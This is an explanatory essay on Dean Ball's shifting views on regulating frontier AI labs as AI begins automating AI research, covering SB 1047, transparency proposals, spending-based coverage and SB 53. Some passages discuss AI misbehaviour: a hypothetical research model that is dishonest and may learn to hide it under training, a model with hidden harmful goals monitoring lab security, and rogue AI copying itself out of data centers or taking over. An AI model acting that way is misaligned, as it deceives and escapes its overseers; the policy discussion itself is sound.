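# Dean Ball on automated AI research as a reason for government oversight of frontier AI

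## Who Dean Ball is, and the 2024 proposal for disclosure by AI labs

Dean Ball is an American writer on AI policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Dean Ball*, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, and wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He became known in 2024 as an opponent of most early proposals to regulate AI. He worked in the White House in 2025 and joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026. During this time he came to argue that targeted government action on the leading AI companies is justified because AI systems are starting to do the research that produces the next AI systems. He mainly wants outside bodies to check whether those companies do what they say about safety.

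Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering behind the next AI systems. If each generation helps build a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that this process speeds up until AI far surpasses humans, within months or a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave figures for the hypothesis in June 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that better methods were already increasing what a lab could do with a given amount of computing power roughly threefold a year. With more than 100,000 times as many researchers, all of them AI systems working day and night, he thought a lab could achieve a 100,000-fold increase in a year.

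People who argue about government oversight of AI are often arguing about different questions. One is what should prompt government to begin oversight, or the reason to act. The other is which firms or models a rule should cover. A statute answers the second question with a coverage threshold, a legal test that a firm or model either meets or doesn't. Someone can think automated research is an excellent reason to act without knowing how to write a test that catches the right companies. People conflated the two questions in the first big American fight over AI law, in California in 2024.

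### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, aimed at AI models larger than any then on the market. Its coverage threshold was a compute threshold: the developer had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. That is a count of every operation in the training run, and not a speed. (The bill separately defined a large computing cluster by its speed, 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster running flat out would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to get through 10^26 operations.)

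Early drafts also covered smaller models of comparable ability. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, from May 2024, Ball complained that nobody knew what "similar general capability" meant. The version that lawmakers passed at the end of August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced this test with a cost test. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million.

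Developers of covered models had to write a safety and security plan before training began, publish a redacted copy, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They also had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could sue, and if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

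The bill also touched on automated AI research, though few of the arguments about the bill depended on that part. A developer's tests had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might lead to a critical harm. The developer also had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluating that model. As worded, this requirement seems to cover using the model within the company to develop its successor.

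On the day the text of California's AI bill appeared, Ball stayed up until one in the morning reading it and writing a post titled "California's Effort to Strangle AI". In April, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he called the bill's references to models that commit crimes on their own and model weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction ..." He also said that developers would have to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. Many opponents made a similar complaint. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* responded that by the time a group of Caltech researchers repeated the point in a letter, the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.

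By August, Ball had reduced his case to three objections, which he set out in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. The proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would lack expertise and would face pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatened. The bill required compliance with safety standards that did not yet exist. Its liability rules would make it very hard to release a frontier model openly, for anyone to download and modify, because the original developer could be held responsible for what others later did with it.

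Wiener's last amendments, many of them suggested by the AI company Anthropic, addressed some of Ball's objections. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the Frontier Model Division as eliminated, and describes statements of compliance that follow the ordinary law on false documents. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Ball was still not satisfied. He wrote that a new Board of Frontier Models kept the Division's important functions, including the power to issue safety guidelines that would become rules. He had also hoped that a good safety plan would largely settle whether a developer was liable. The final text made the plan's quality "relevant but not conclusive", and he feared that courts would impose something close to strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. That was a prediction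 about judges and juries, since the text itself required only reasonable care. His complaint about the Board is better supported, because the bill did give the state a standing body with a say over which models the law would cover.

Ball's underlying view was that "public policy should react to known facts," and he did not consider an eminent scientist's opinion sufficient. He acknowledged that models might become dangerous enough to justify a law like SB 1047, and promised to change his mind if he saw evidence of that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September.

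### What o1 changed

Some of the evidence had come two weeks earlier, on September 12, when OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train the model to reason through a problem at length before answering. The longer the model worked on a hard high-school mathematics exam, the better it scored.

Ball responded the following week in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, which was mostly about which models regulation should cover. He argued that if a smaller model can beat a larger one by using more computation to answer, the number of operations used in training is a poor guide to which models deserve attention. He took this argument much further in 2025. He treated o1 as one more reason to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. But he also wrote that the path to "AI that can automate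 scientific research, complex software engineering, and much else" was clearer than ever, and that he expected to see it by the end of the decade. He was writing about science in general and did not single out AI research.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ball recalled trying o1 a little and finding it "pretty apparent to me how quickly this was going to ramp up." Superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, now seemed close to him, and he thought stronger versions of the same kind of model could settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He partly credited his shift to conversations with the people behind SB 1047, and admitted that he had at first been a bit too optimistic about reinforcement learning.

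Ball's statements from 2024 support what he later said about o1, but they show stronger opposition to SB 1047 than he recalled. He told 80,000 Hours that the last amendments left him "moderately opposed", whereas in August 2024 he had called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and closed by repeating that it was an effort to strangle AI. In late 2024, he and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a joint interview on *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, in the episode "AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections". Ball said there that his forecasts had barely changed since August, but that he had become confident enough in his hunch to base policy on it. He cited o1 and a new Anthropic system that could operate a computer as the reasons.

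### The four measures

Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, was an unlikely partner for Ball. He had spent about two years at OpenAI, forecasting and working on what policies the company should adopt as AI approached human level. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost hope that it would behave responsibly. He risked losing stock worth millions of dollars by refusing to sign exit papers that barred him from criticizing the company, but OpenAI changed the policy after a public outcry and he kept the stock. Ball admired Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which had described the AI of 2024 with uncomfortable accuracy, and said it made Kokotajlo's warnings hard to dismiss.

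On October 15, 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. They began with the gap between what the public knew and what a handful of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general models, knew. The most advanced research took place inside these labs, which rarely published it. All of the companies said that AI policy should come out of democratic deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo argued that citizens can't deliberate about systems they know nothing about, and might pass harmful laws or fail to pass a needed one. They also warned that a company could build a system of "world-changing capability" more or less in secret, with only its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials aware of it. They called such an imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government."

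It makes sense that disclosure appealed to Ball, given his August post. If policy should react to known facts, and the labs hold those facts, then disclosure has to come before almost everything else.

They proposed four measures, any of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

1. When a lab first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", it tells the public. It discloses the fact and keeps the method to itself. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass the news on without naming the lab.
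2. Labs publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as OpenAI did with its "model spec" and Anthropic with its "constitution". Users could then tell an intended behavior from a malfunction, and outsiders could spot mistakes in the principles.
3. Labs publish safety cases, which are their arguments for why a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. These would deal with internal models too, with sensitive parts blacked out. No regulator would approve them. Scientists and the public would read them and criticize.
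4. Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, along the lines of the final version of SB 1047.

The others depend on the fourth. Ball explained on The Cognitive Revolution that a regime without government audits needs some other means of enforcement. He relied on employees who know that their company has broken its own published plan and can safely tell the government.

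Ball and Kokotajlo never mention automated AI research in the op-ed. Under their proposal, a lab would have to disclose when a model reaches a major capability "as measured by the lab's own safety plan". Ball's example on the podcast was a model crossing from one of Anthropic's AI safety levels to the next. An AI system that could do the work of AI researchers would therefore trigger disclosure only if the lab had listed that ability in its plan. Ball and Kokotajlo also set no threshold for which companies would be covered, though they refer to frontier companies and name OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta.

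### Automated research, in Ball's words and Kokotajlo's

On the podcast, recorded within weeks of the op-ed, Ball said, "I do think automated research is going to happen." To people who called it science fiction, he replied that it was "happening right now". This does not contradict his position in April, when his target was models that turn criminal or escape, but it is a striking shift for a few months.

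In Kokotajlo's account, AI systems first write pieces of code, which human engineers check. Then the systems write all of the code, and the engineers act as managers who choose the experiments and judge the results. Finally the systems judge the results better than humans do, and the scientists only read reports on the work because intervening would make it worse. He thought a year might then bring as much progress as the previous ten, and called that estimate conservative.

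Ball expected progress to be more uneven. He thought automation would speed up work on the thousands of small engineering tricks that make a model cheaper and faster, so that what used to take a year or more might take a month or two. But these tricks would start to run out, and further progress would then need far more computing power, which takes years to build. Kokotajlo answered that the chips already in place would be enough to reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. Ball agreed "completely" and said the bottleneck he expected would come after that.

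Kokotajlo, not Ball, tied automated research to the case for disclosure. He described a hypothetical lab that is using a model to automate most of its research and finds that the model is sometimes dishonest. If the lab stopped, it would fall behind. Someone suggests penalizing the dishonest answers in training until no more turn up. That may cure the dishonesty, or it may teach the model to hide it, and a few people with "massive conflicts of interest" would decide in private whether to do it. Kokotajlo wanted employees to be able to take such a case to government experts. Ball's own reasons for transparency were concentrated power and a badly informed public debate. In 2024 he already believed that AI research would be automated, but he did not yet cite this as a reason to act.

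### Who checks the labs?

The two still disagreed on several points. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moved decisions about frontier AI from the companies to government and the public, and saw transparency as the groundwork for it. Ball thought the labs should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He considered them, OpenAI included, "pretty responsible actors", while Kokotajlo expected competition to make decent people talk themselves into taking too much risk. They also disagreed about how much room for error there is in making AI systems behave as intended. Ball's instinct was that engineers would muddle through. Kokotajlo compared the problem to rocketry, where a company can learn from blowing up test rockets but can't work that way once people are on board. Ball conceded that he did not know who was right, and that the labs had every incentive to share his instinct.

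That concession points to the weakest part of the op-ed. If the lab's own plan defines a major capability, then the lab decides what it has to disclose. Ball would have required every lab to publish a plan, but a company that preferred silence could write a vague one or set a high threshold for what counts as a major capability. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said a lab might also avoid disclosure by abandoning written principles and simply training its models on users' ratings, or by pushing out the employees most likely to speak up. Ball replied that perhaps 250 people across the industry really mattered, that many of them had integrity, and that the companies couldn't do without them. "But it's a bet," he added. Kokotajlo agreed that the protections might fail if the companies kept such people out of the important decisions.

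In Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raised the general objection that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." The article cites Ball and Kokotajlo with approval and suggests third-party audits as one remedy. Labenz had pressed for the same thing on the podcast.

Kokotajlo said yes at once. He had predicted that Ball would refuse, but Ball accepted that there should be a check. He did not want government to do it, because he expected officials to focus on offensive language and miss the serious dangers, and because he thought close ties with Washington would turn the labs into instruments of American power. He wanted private institutions to evaluate the labs instead. As examples, he pointed to insurance, which merchants developed over centuries to deal with lost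 cargo and which no modern economy can do without, and to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. He said he was already working on how to bring such institutions about.

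## 2025: which firms to regulate, when to act, and Ball's months in the White House

By March 2025, Ball thought AI systems might start automating AI research before the end of the year. In *Where We Are Headed*, an essay from that month, he argued that most sciences would automate slowly because scientists have to test their ideas in the physical world, which takes money and laboratory space no matter how many ideas AI supplies. Researchers can do AI research entirely on computers, so he expected it to be among the first kinds of work that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over on a wide scale. In the essay, he recommended only that the labs study how the change affected their own organizations, so that other industries could learn from it.

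He did not suggest oversight. Automated research mattered more to his work on coverage, meaning which companies a law should apply to.

### Regulating firms instead of models

Ball told 80,000 Hours that after SB 1047 he decided to solve the threshold problem himself. Before joining the government, he wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper on July 7, 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company based on what it is or spends. They left open what the company would have to do. They listed options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, but went no further than calling some kind of transparency requirement prudent.

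Ball and Ramakrishnan thought recent experience suggested that the alternative of regulating uses of AI would not be gentler on the companies that invent it. In early 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such a law would also do little about dangers specific to frontier AI. If training has made a model deceptive, its users will rarely be able to tell, and they may be the people it deceives.

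The other alternative is to regulate models, as SB 1047 would have done. The two authors started from Ball's point about o1, that the number of training operations alone no longer indicated what a model could do. Those operations had also become hard to count, because it was unclear whether to include the computation that generates artificial training data, runs that fail and restart, or learning that continues after a model's release. Lawmakers could answer any of these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whatever accounting kept a model just under the threshold.

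Automated research raises a harder question of the same kind. Suppose a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model that falls below the threshold. Does the law cover the new model because a covered one helped invent it? Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the answer should change if human researchers also contributed a great deal, and what should happen if the new model discovers another design.

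In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, above a legal threshold of 10^26. The model finds a design that gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, so an equally capable successor needs only 2 × 10^26 ÷ 4 = 5 × 10^25, which is half the threshold, and the law does not cover it. After a second fourfold saving, the lab could stay below the threshold with a model that would have taken almost 1.6 × 10^27 operations by the original methods. But if the lab spends $3 billion a year on AI research, a spending test of $1 billion covers it throughout, and nobody has to trace which earlier models its new ones came from.

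In practice, a lab would probably use the saving to build a better model. If it trained the new design with 2 × 10^26 operations, the model would be over the threshold again. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted this, and expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025. They objected that many weaker models would exceed it too, so regulators with little technical expertise would have to spread their attention across all of them.

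They also thought some risks belong to a firm as a whole. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, a risk unrelated to any model's properties. Or it might use a model with hidden harmful goals to build new models and monitor its security, and the flaw could spread through everything the company makes. They compared frontier labs to banks, whose products change constantly and can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own processes fail. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it once.

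Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on "covered artificial intelligence research and development", or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The term roughly means work intended to produce general AI that can match or surpass typical human thinking. The figure was an illustration, and they suggested that legislators could change it or count only spending on computing power.

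Ball told 80,000 Hours that big companies already track research spending because they can deduct it from their taxes, and he agreed that they would sooner overstate it than understate it. But a tax return doesn't show how much of a large technology company's research budget went to general AI rather than to products such as phones and maps. Lawyers could argue about that division, as they could about training operations. The argument would matter only for firms near $1 billion, because a lab that spends many times that couldn't plausibly claim to spend less.

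A compromise between the two approaches is to regulate the whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this a sensible intermediate step. This rule would solve the successor problem for the lab in the example, because that lab trained a covered model first. It would not cover a competitor that learned of the efficient design and never trained a model above the threshold.

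Ball and Ramakrishnan distrusted regulating firms based on whether their models are dangerous, because researchers disagreed about which properties are dangerous and what evidence would reveal them. They also expected such properties to emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous capability brought a lab under the law, the lab would have a reason not to look. That would be especially harmful because the public depends on the labs' own tests for much of what it knows. In a footnote, however, they allowed that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose system "clearly exhibits" certain highly dangerous capabilities, provided that legislators wrote the rule with caution.

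Ball and Ramakrishnan addressed two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labor law by treating related companies as one, and it would be hard to hide with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, so that a much smaller company's model could help someone build a biological weapon. They replied that the leading firms would still pose special risks and need their own rules, but admitted that they had no "very good answer" for everyone else. They favored heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worried that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal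 liberty.

Automated research makes this gap worse. The more efficient designs that make a compute threshold ineffective also lower the cost of building a model that is dangerous to any given degree, and once those designs spread, companies spending far less than $1 billion can use them. A spending test keeps the law focused on the leading firms, as its designers intended, but it doesn't show when last year's dangerous capability has become cheap.

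### Ball in the White House

By the time the Carnegie paper came out, Ball was in government. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 as a senior policy advisor on AI and emerging technology, and announced his departure on August 11. He told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, that officials had described the job as largely leading the drafting of an AI action plan. He thought he could do that well, but that carrying one out took different skills. The interview series Statecraft called him the plan's "organizing author".

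The White House published the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* on July 23. Its parts on innovation and infrastructure discuss research at length, including automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry and biology, and a Defense Department program to make AI systems easier to understand and control. They contain nothing about AI systems doing AI research, no spending test, and no requirement that frontier labs disclose anything.

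The Plan sets out the president's policy, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of Ball's own opinions. The Carnegie paper, by contrast, carries a notice that its views are the authors' own. Still, some of the Plan clearly reflects Ball's interests. He had published a report on automated laboratories in March, and his essay from that month may explain why the Plan gave them so much attention and AI research none: chemists, unlike AI researchers, need someone to build more laboratories.

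Ball and the administration agreed only in part on state laws. The Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposed keeping federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, though it also said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". A few weeks after he left the White House, Ball publicly supported California's SB 53, Senator Wiener's frontier AI law and a less demanding successor to his SB 1047.

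### Early rules or late ones

Ball explained his support for SB 53 in *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in September 2025. He again said o1 had made him confident enough about catastrophic risks to back such a law. He would let a speculative picture of the future guide his personal decisions, but he wanted much better evidence before recommending a policy that would place a real burden on millions of people.

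In the same essay he returned to a prediction from the start of the year that AI would begin to automate meaningful fractions of research and engineering at the frontier labs by the end of 2025. He said this had happened "in some way or another", but he did not treat it as a reason to act. He guessed that truly transformative AI would arrive between 2029 and 2035, and thought policy should not rest on "technological breakthroughs that have not happened". He still expected diminishing returns and a shortage of chips to slow automated research. He told 80,000 Hours that automated research would also need people with big ideas in the near term.

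Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours on September 24, challenged his preference for waiting. Wiblin argued that if government waits until a danger is plainly visible, it may not have time to build the institutions that could deal with it. He said that acting somewhat early would let officials see how rules work and improve them year by year. He also doubted that a calmer moment would ever come, since AI would keep changing.

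Ball replied that government in a democracy is supposed to be reactive, responding to what people already want. He made an exception for threats that experts understand well. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that quantum computers could break much of today's cryptography, so it makes sense to develop replacements before anyone builds such a machine. Biosecurity and cybersecurity were similar enough to justify early work. But nobody knew, for example, how AI systems would come to learn continuously. They might keep more text in view, which would change little about how to govern them, or they might constantly rewrite their own internal settings, which would create very different risks. A law written for one case could be useless or harmful in the other.

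Ball gave examples of early laws going badly. He said the European Union had passed 110 pages of law requiring companies to do a good job with AI, and that officials and companies had then spent their time asking each other what that meant. Colorado had passed a related law and kept delaying it. Wiblin hoped legislatures would improve the rules year by year, but he admitted that they often don't return to laws they have passed.

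Ball drew too broad a conclusion from his favorite example, the compute threshold in SB 1047. It is a good reason not to fix a technical measurement in a statute, but a much weaker reason to delay a disclosure requirement. Ball himself backed SB 53 although it kept a compute threshold "despite my best efforts". He also observed that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but one year without a catastrophe is very little evidence about the value of a law meant to prevent rare disasters.

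Ball's own history partly supports Wiblin's concern about time. He changed his mind after only a few weeks with o1, but California took another year to produce a law he liked. Such a delay may be tolerable while AI improves at a familiar pace. But if automated research fits several years of progress into one, a government that waits for proof could write rules for systems that are already several generations old.

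A reader who commented on *How I Approach AI Policy* raised another difficulty. Ball had predicted that the politics of AI would become coarser and more populist as the technology's effects grew. The reader asked whether waiting to learn more might mean losing the ability to pass a sensible law at all. This seems the best objection to Ball's position, because it relies on his own forecast and doesn't require anyone to believe in an intelligence explosion.

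Still, the two men disagreed less than it seems. Both wanted more transparency and more research into how AI systems work. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already written that frontier regulation should help the public understand dangers before they are obvious, which is a form of early action. But Ball wanted to delay rules that presume a particular danger or kind of machine.

### Rogue AI

Wiblin suspected that much of the disagreement about policy stemmed from differing views on rogue AI, meaning an AI system that escapes human control and acts against people. Ball considered the odds of this "quite low", though not zero. He told 80,000 Hours that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, so an AI system seeking power would probably get it by creating economic value. He also expected it to take decades to connect AI to enough of the physical world for a violent takeover.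 When Wiblin suggested that armies might hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, Ball answered that in government he had seen the opposite problem, with the military struggling to use AI at all.

He made the argument more fully in 2026, in an essay called *2023*. His main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Ball argued that intelligence is not the same as knowledge, and that greater intelligence doesn't speed up the gaining of some knowledge. He asked readers to imagine a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. He claimed that no AI system, however intelligent, could work out exactly where every river and lake will lie in 50 years any faster than the planet will form them. Other knowledge exists only in organizations like the chipmaker TSMC, where no single employee has all of it. Taking over the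 world would require capital, experiments, hidden information and a way past many layers of human oversight. He thought a hostile system would fail even if nobody had built safeguards into it.

A reader commented on the essay that this standard is far too high. The reader argued that people build extremely complicated chipmaking machines without being able to predict the course of every river, and that an AI system that could do all human work would not need that ability either. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, AI takes over through political maneuvering, industrial growth and biological weapons. Ball's essay partly supports the reader's reply. He imagined a future version of Anthropic's model Claude so deeply embedded in infrastructure and large organizations that Americans could hardly picture life without it. A system in that position would already have much of the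 access that Ball thought it would struggle to obtain.

His question is still reasonable. He called existential catastrophe "highly unlikely", not impossible, and it is fair to ask how much a very intelligent system could do while it waits for experiments to finish. Killing every human might be extremely difficult, but it looks much easier for it to persuade people or copy itself out of a data center, so the answer depends on which of these abilities a takeover needs. The argument from slow experiments is weakest for AI research, as Ball's March 2025 essay makes clear, because those experiments run on computers. They still need chips, but they don't depend on slow natural processes such as 50 years of rainfall.

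Ball supported oversight of the labs despite his doubts about rogue AI. Wiblin put the risk at around 10 percent and listed measures that might reduce it without a global ban, such as transparency requirements and using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of them would be useful in many different futures. He thought the danger of deliberate misuse of AI was reason enough for someone to examine how frontier labs measure and reduce the biggest risks. He still wanted private bodies to do this, and now imagined government chartering them.

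## February 2026: the case for outside checks on labs that automate research

In September 2025, Ball wrote that policy should not rest on technological breakthroughs that hadn't happened. Five months later, in two essays, he argued that automated AI research had gone far enough to justify action, even though nobody knew where it would lead. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published on February 5, 2026, he described what automation might do to the pace of AI progress. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published a week later, he proposed that independent experts check whether frontier labs keep their own safety promises.

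### What Ball assumed

Ball gave four reasons to believe that AI systems would soon do a substantial share of AI research. First, much AI research consists of tasks such as making software run faster, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces. Second, much of this work is software engineering. Third, AI models are becoming very competent, though they are not yet geniuses. Fourth, the labs' leaders and staff are sincere when they call automation a near-term goal and report that AI already writes much of their code. OpenAI publicly planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months, and a fully automated workforce in about two years.

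The last reason is the hardest for outsiders to check, and companies raising money have an incentive to exaggerate. On the day Part I came out, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and said its researchers had used the model to find faults in its own training run. Ball took this as showing that automation had begun. But this was again a company describing itself, so his argument for outside checks starts from the labs' own claims. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone who used the coding models could judge their competence directly.

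Experts disagreed about what such reports meant. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw the labs' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### A lab with 1,000 researchers

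To show how much could depend on the details, Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 research and engineering staff, 800 looking for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 looking for new methods. Both groups design experiments, write code to run them and analyze the results.

Ball started from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers at a lab improve algorithmic efficiency by about 400% a year. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods achieve the same performance with less computing power. Ball uses "400%" and "4 times" interchangeably and clearly means fourfold, though a 400% increase is strictly fivefold.

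If ten times as many researchers found ten times the gains, the yearly figure would be 4,000%. Ball thought this unlikely, because the human staff may already be finding most of the practical improvements. Automation might then only double the figure to 800%, or raise it by a fifth to 480%. In his most pessimistic case, there are no extra gains to find, and the lab only reaches the same ones sooner. The table shows what his figures imply for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

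| Yearly gain | Multiplier | Operations for an equally good model a year later | Years of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400% | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 480% | 4.8 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 |
| 800% | 8 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.5 |
| 4,000% | 40 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 |

The last column reflects the fact that efficiency gains multiply. At the normal rate of 4-fold a year, a lab that did two years of work in one would gain 16-fold (4 × 4). Ball's "double" is an 8-fold gain, or a year and a half of progress in a year, since 4^1.5 = 8. Even his extreme case falls well short of ten years of progress in one, which would mean a gain of 4^10, or about a million-fold. Kokotajlo had called ten years in one a conservative estimate in 2024. Ball's example makes automated research look less extreme than the intelligence explosion he considers in Part II.

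The effect on the other 200 researchers is harder to quantify. Ball thought models were still unreliable at running experiments over several days and very poor at coming up with interesting hypotheses. But a brilliant researcher might not need models to supply the ideas. Instead of spending months recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power, as they do now, such a researcher could have many automated juniors try countless versions of one idea. How much this helps depends on how many good ideas remain and how many of them need new data from the physical world. For example, robots might learn all manual labor from enough recordings of human perception, but automated researchers can't collect those recordings.

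### The limits on acceleration

In September 2025, Ball had expected three things to hold automated research back: the need for big ideas, a shortage of chips and diminishing returns. He told 80,000 Hours that a model able to pursue a big idea for weeks or months was still some way off. He expected chips to stay scarce for at least five years, partly because automated researchers would take up some of the supply. He thought Kokotajlo treated the supply of algorithmic improvements as almost infinite. Ball instead pictured a series of small S-shaped curves, and thought automation would speed up progress along them but they would still flatten out.

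Ball repeated all three limits in Part I. He added that a tenfold increase in computing power might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9%. People would also keep fighting over which projects got the chips. But he now gave more weight to the computing power about to become available. Labs would open far larger data centers within the year, and nobody had yet seen a model trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He considered it conservative to forecast that AI would progress faster in 2026 than in any earlier year.

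Kokotajlo commented on Part II because he worried that readers would think believers in an intelligence explosion expected it immediately. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that current AI systems sped up research and development by less than 50% overall, because they could do only parts of the work. If that applied evenly to efficiency research, Ball's 800% case would be the upper limit. Kokotajlo expected the explosion around the time of full automation, which was probably some years off but could conceivably come later in 2026.

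Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted that the loop would lead to runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he agreed that models were becoming central to AI development and that the year would bring a big step, but he expected progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He argued that AI agents do well at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Executives would still decide which expensive experiments to run. Each extra agent would also help less than the last. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, some people can use 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 tasks a day.

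Lambert illustrated the last point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, then *n* workers speed up the whole job by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*). If a fifth of the work on a new model has to wait for a few people's judgment, the whole can't go more than five times as fast, however many agents do the rest. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that the means of dividing up research and combining the results have usually kept pace with the number of researchers, but might not if that number suddenly increases sharply.

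Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only while humans still do that fifth. Kokotajlo's forecast is about the moment when AI systems take over the judgment too, and Lambert predicts that they will have the same difficulty managing complexity. Both wrote early in 2026, before most of that year's evidence on the question appeared.

### Uncertainty as a reason to act

In the slowest case Ball considered in Part II, automation would have an effect like that of reasoning models such as o1. Labs had released new models every six to nine months before reasoning models and every three to four months after them, and with automation, noticeably better ones might come every one to two months. In the fastest case, an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence between a few months and a couple of years after automation began in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely. Because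 AI already mattered to the economy and national security, he argued that even the slow case deserved policymakers' attention. He wrote that "the most salient fact" for them was "the uncertainty itself."

In September, Ball had given uncertainty about how AI would develop as a reason to hold off. That can still be consistent with his February case for outside checks if uncertainty counts against some rules and in favor of others. A rule that requires a particular technical solution could be wrong for most of the ways AI might develop, but finding out what the labs are doing is useful in nearly all of them.

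Ball noted that there were no security standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the labs, and no required tests for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He still opposed safety standards set by officials, because he doubted that policymakers could design any of these well and thought an attempt would probably make the labs' practices worse. He also thought more advanced AI would change what standards could achieve and what people wanted from them. For now, he considered trusting the labs "the best option on the table", but he did not want that trust to be blind.

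Ball gave no example of a standard that would make a lab less safe. The European and Colorado laws he criticized earlier support the weaker claim that such rules can cause years of confusion.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The frameworks must describe how a company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance. If harm results from unauthorized access to a model or from a company losing control of it, the company generally has 15 days to tell the state. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent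 risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026).

SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage AI risks if they report serious dangers or violations. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers every month. Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for this kind of protection in 2024.

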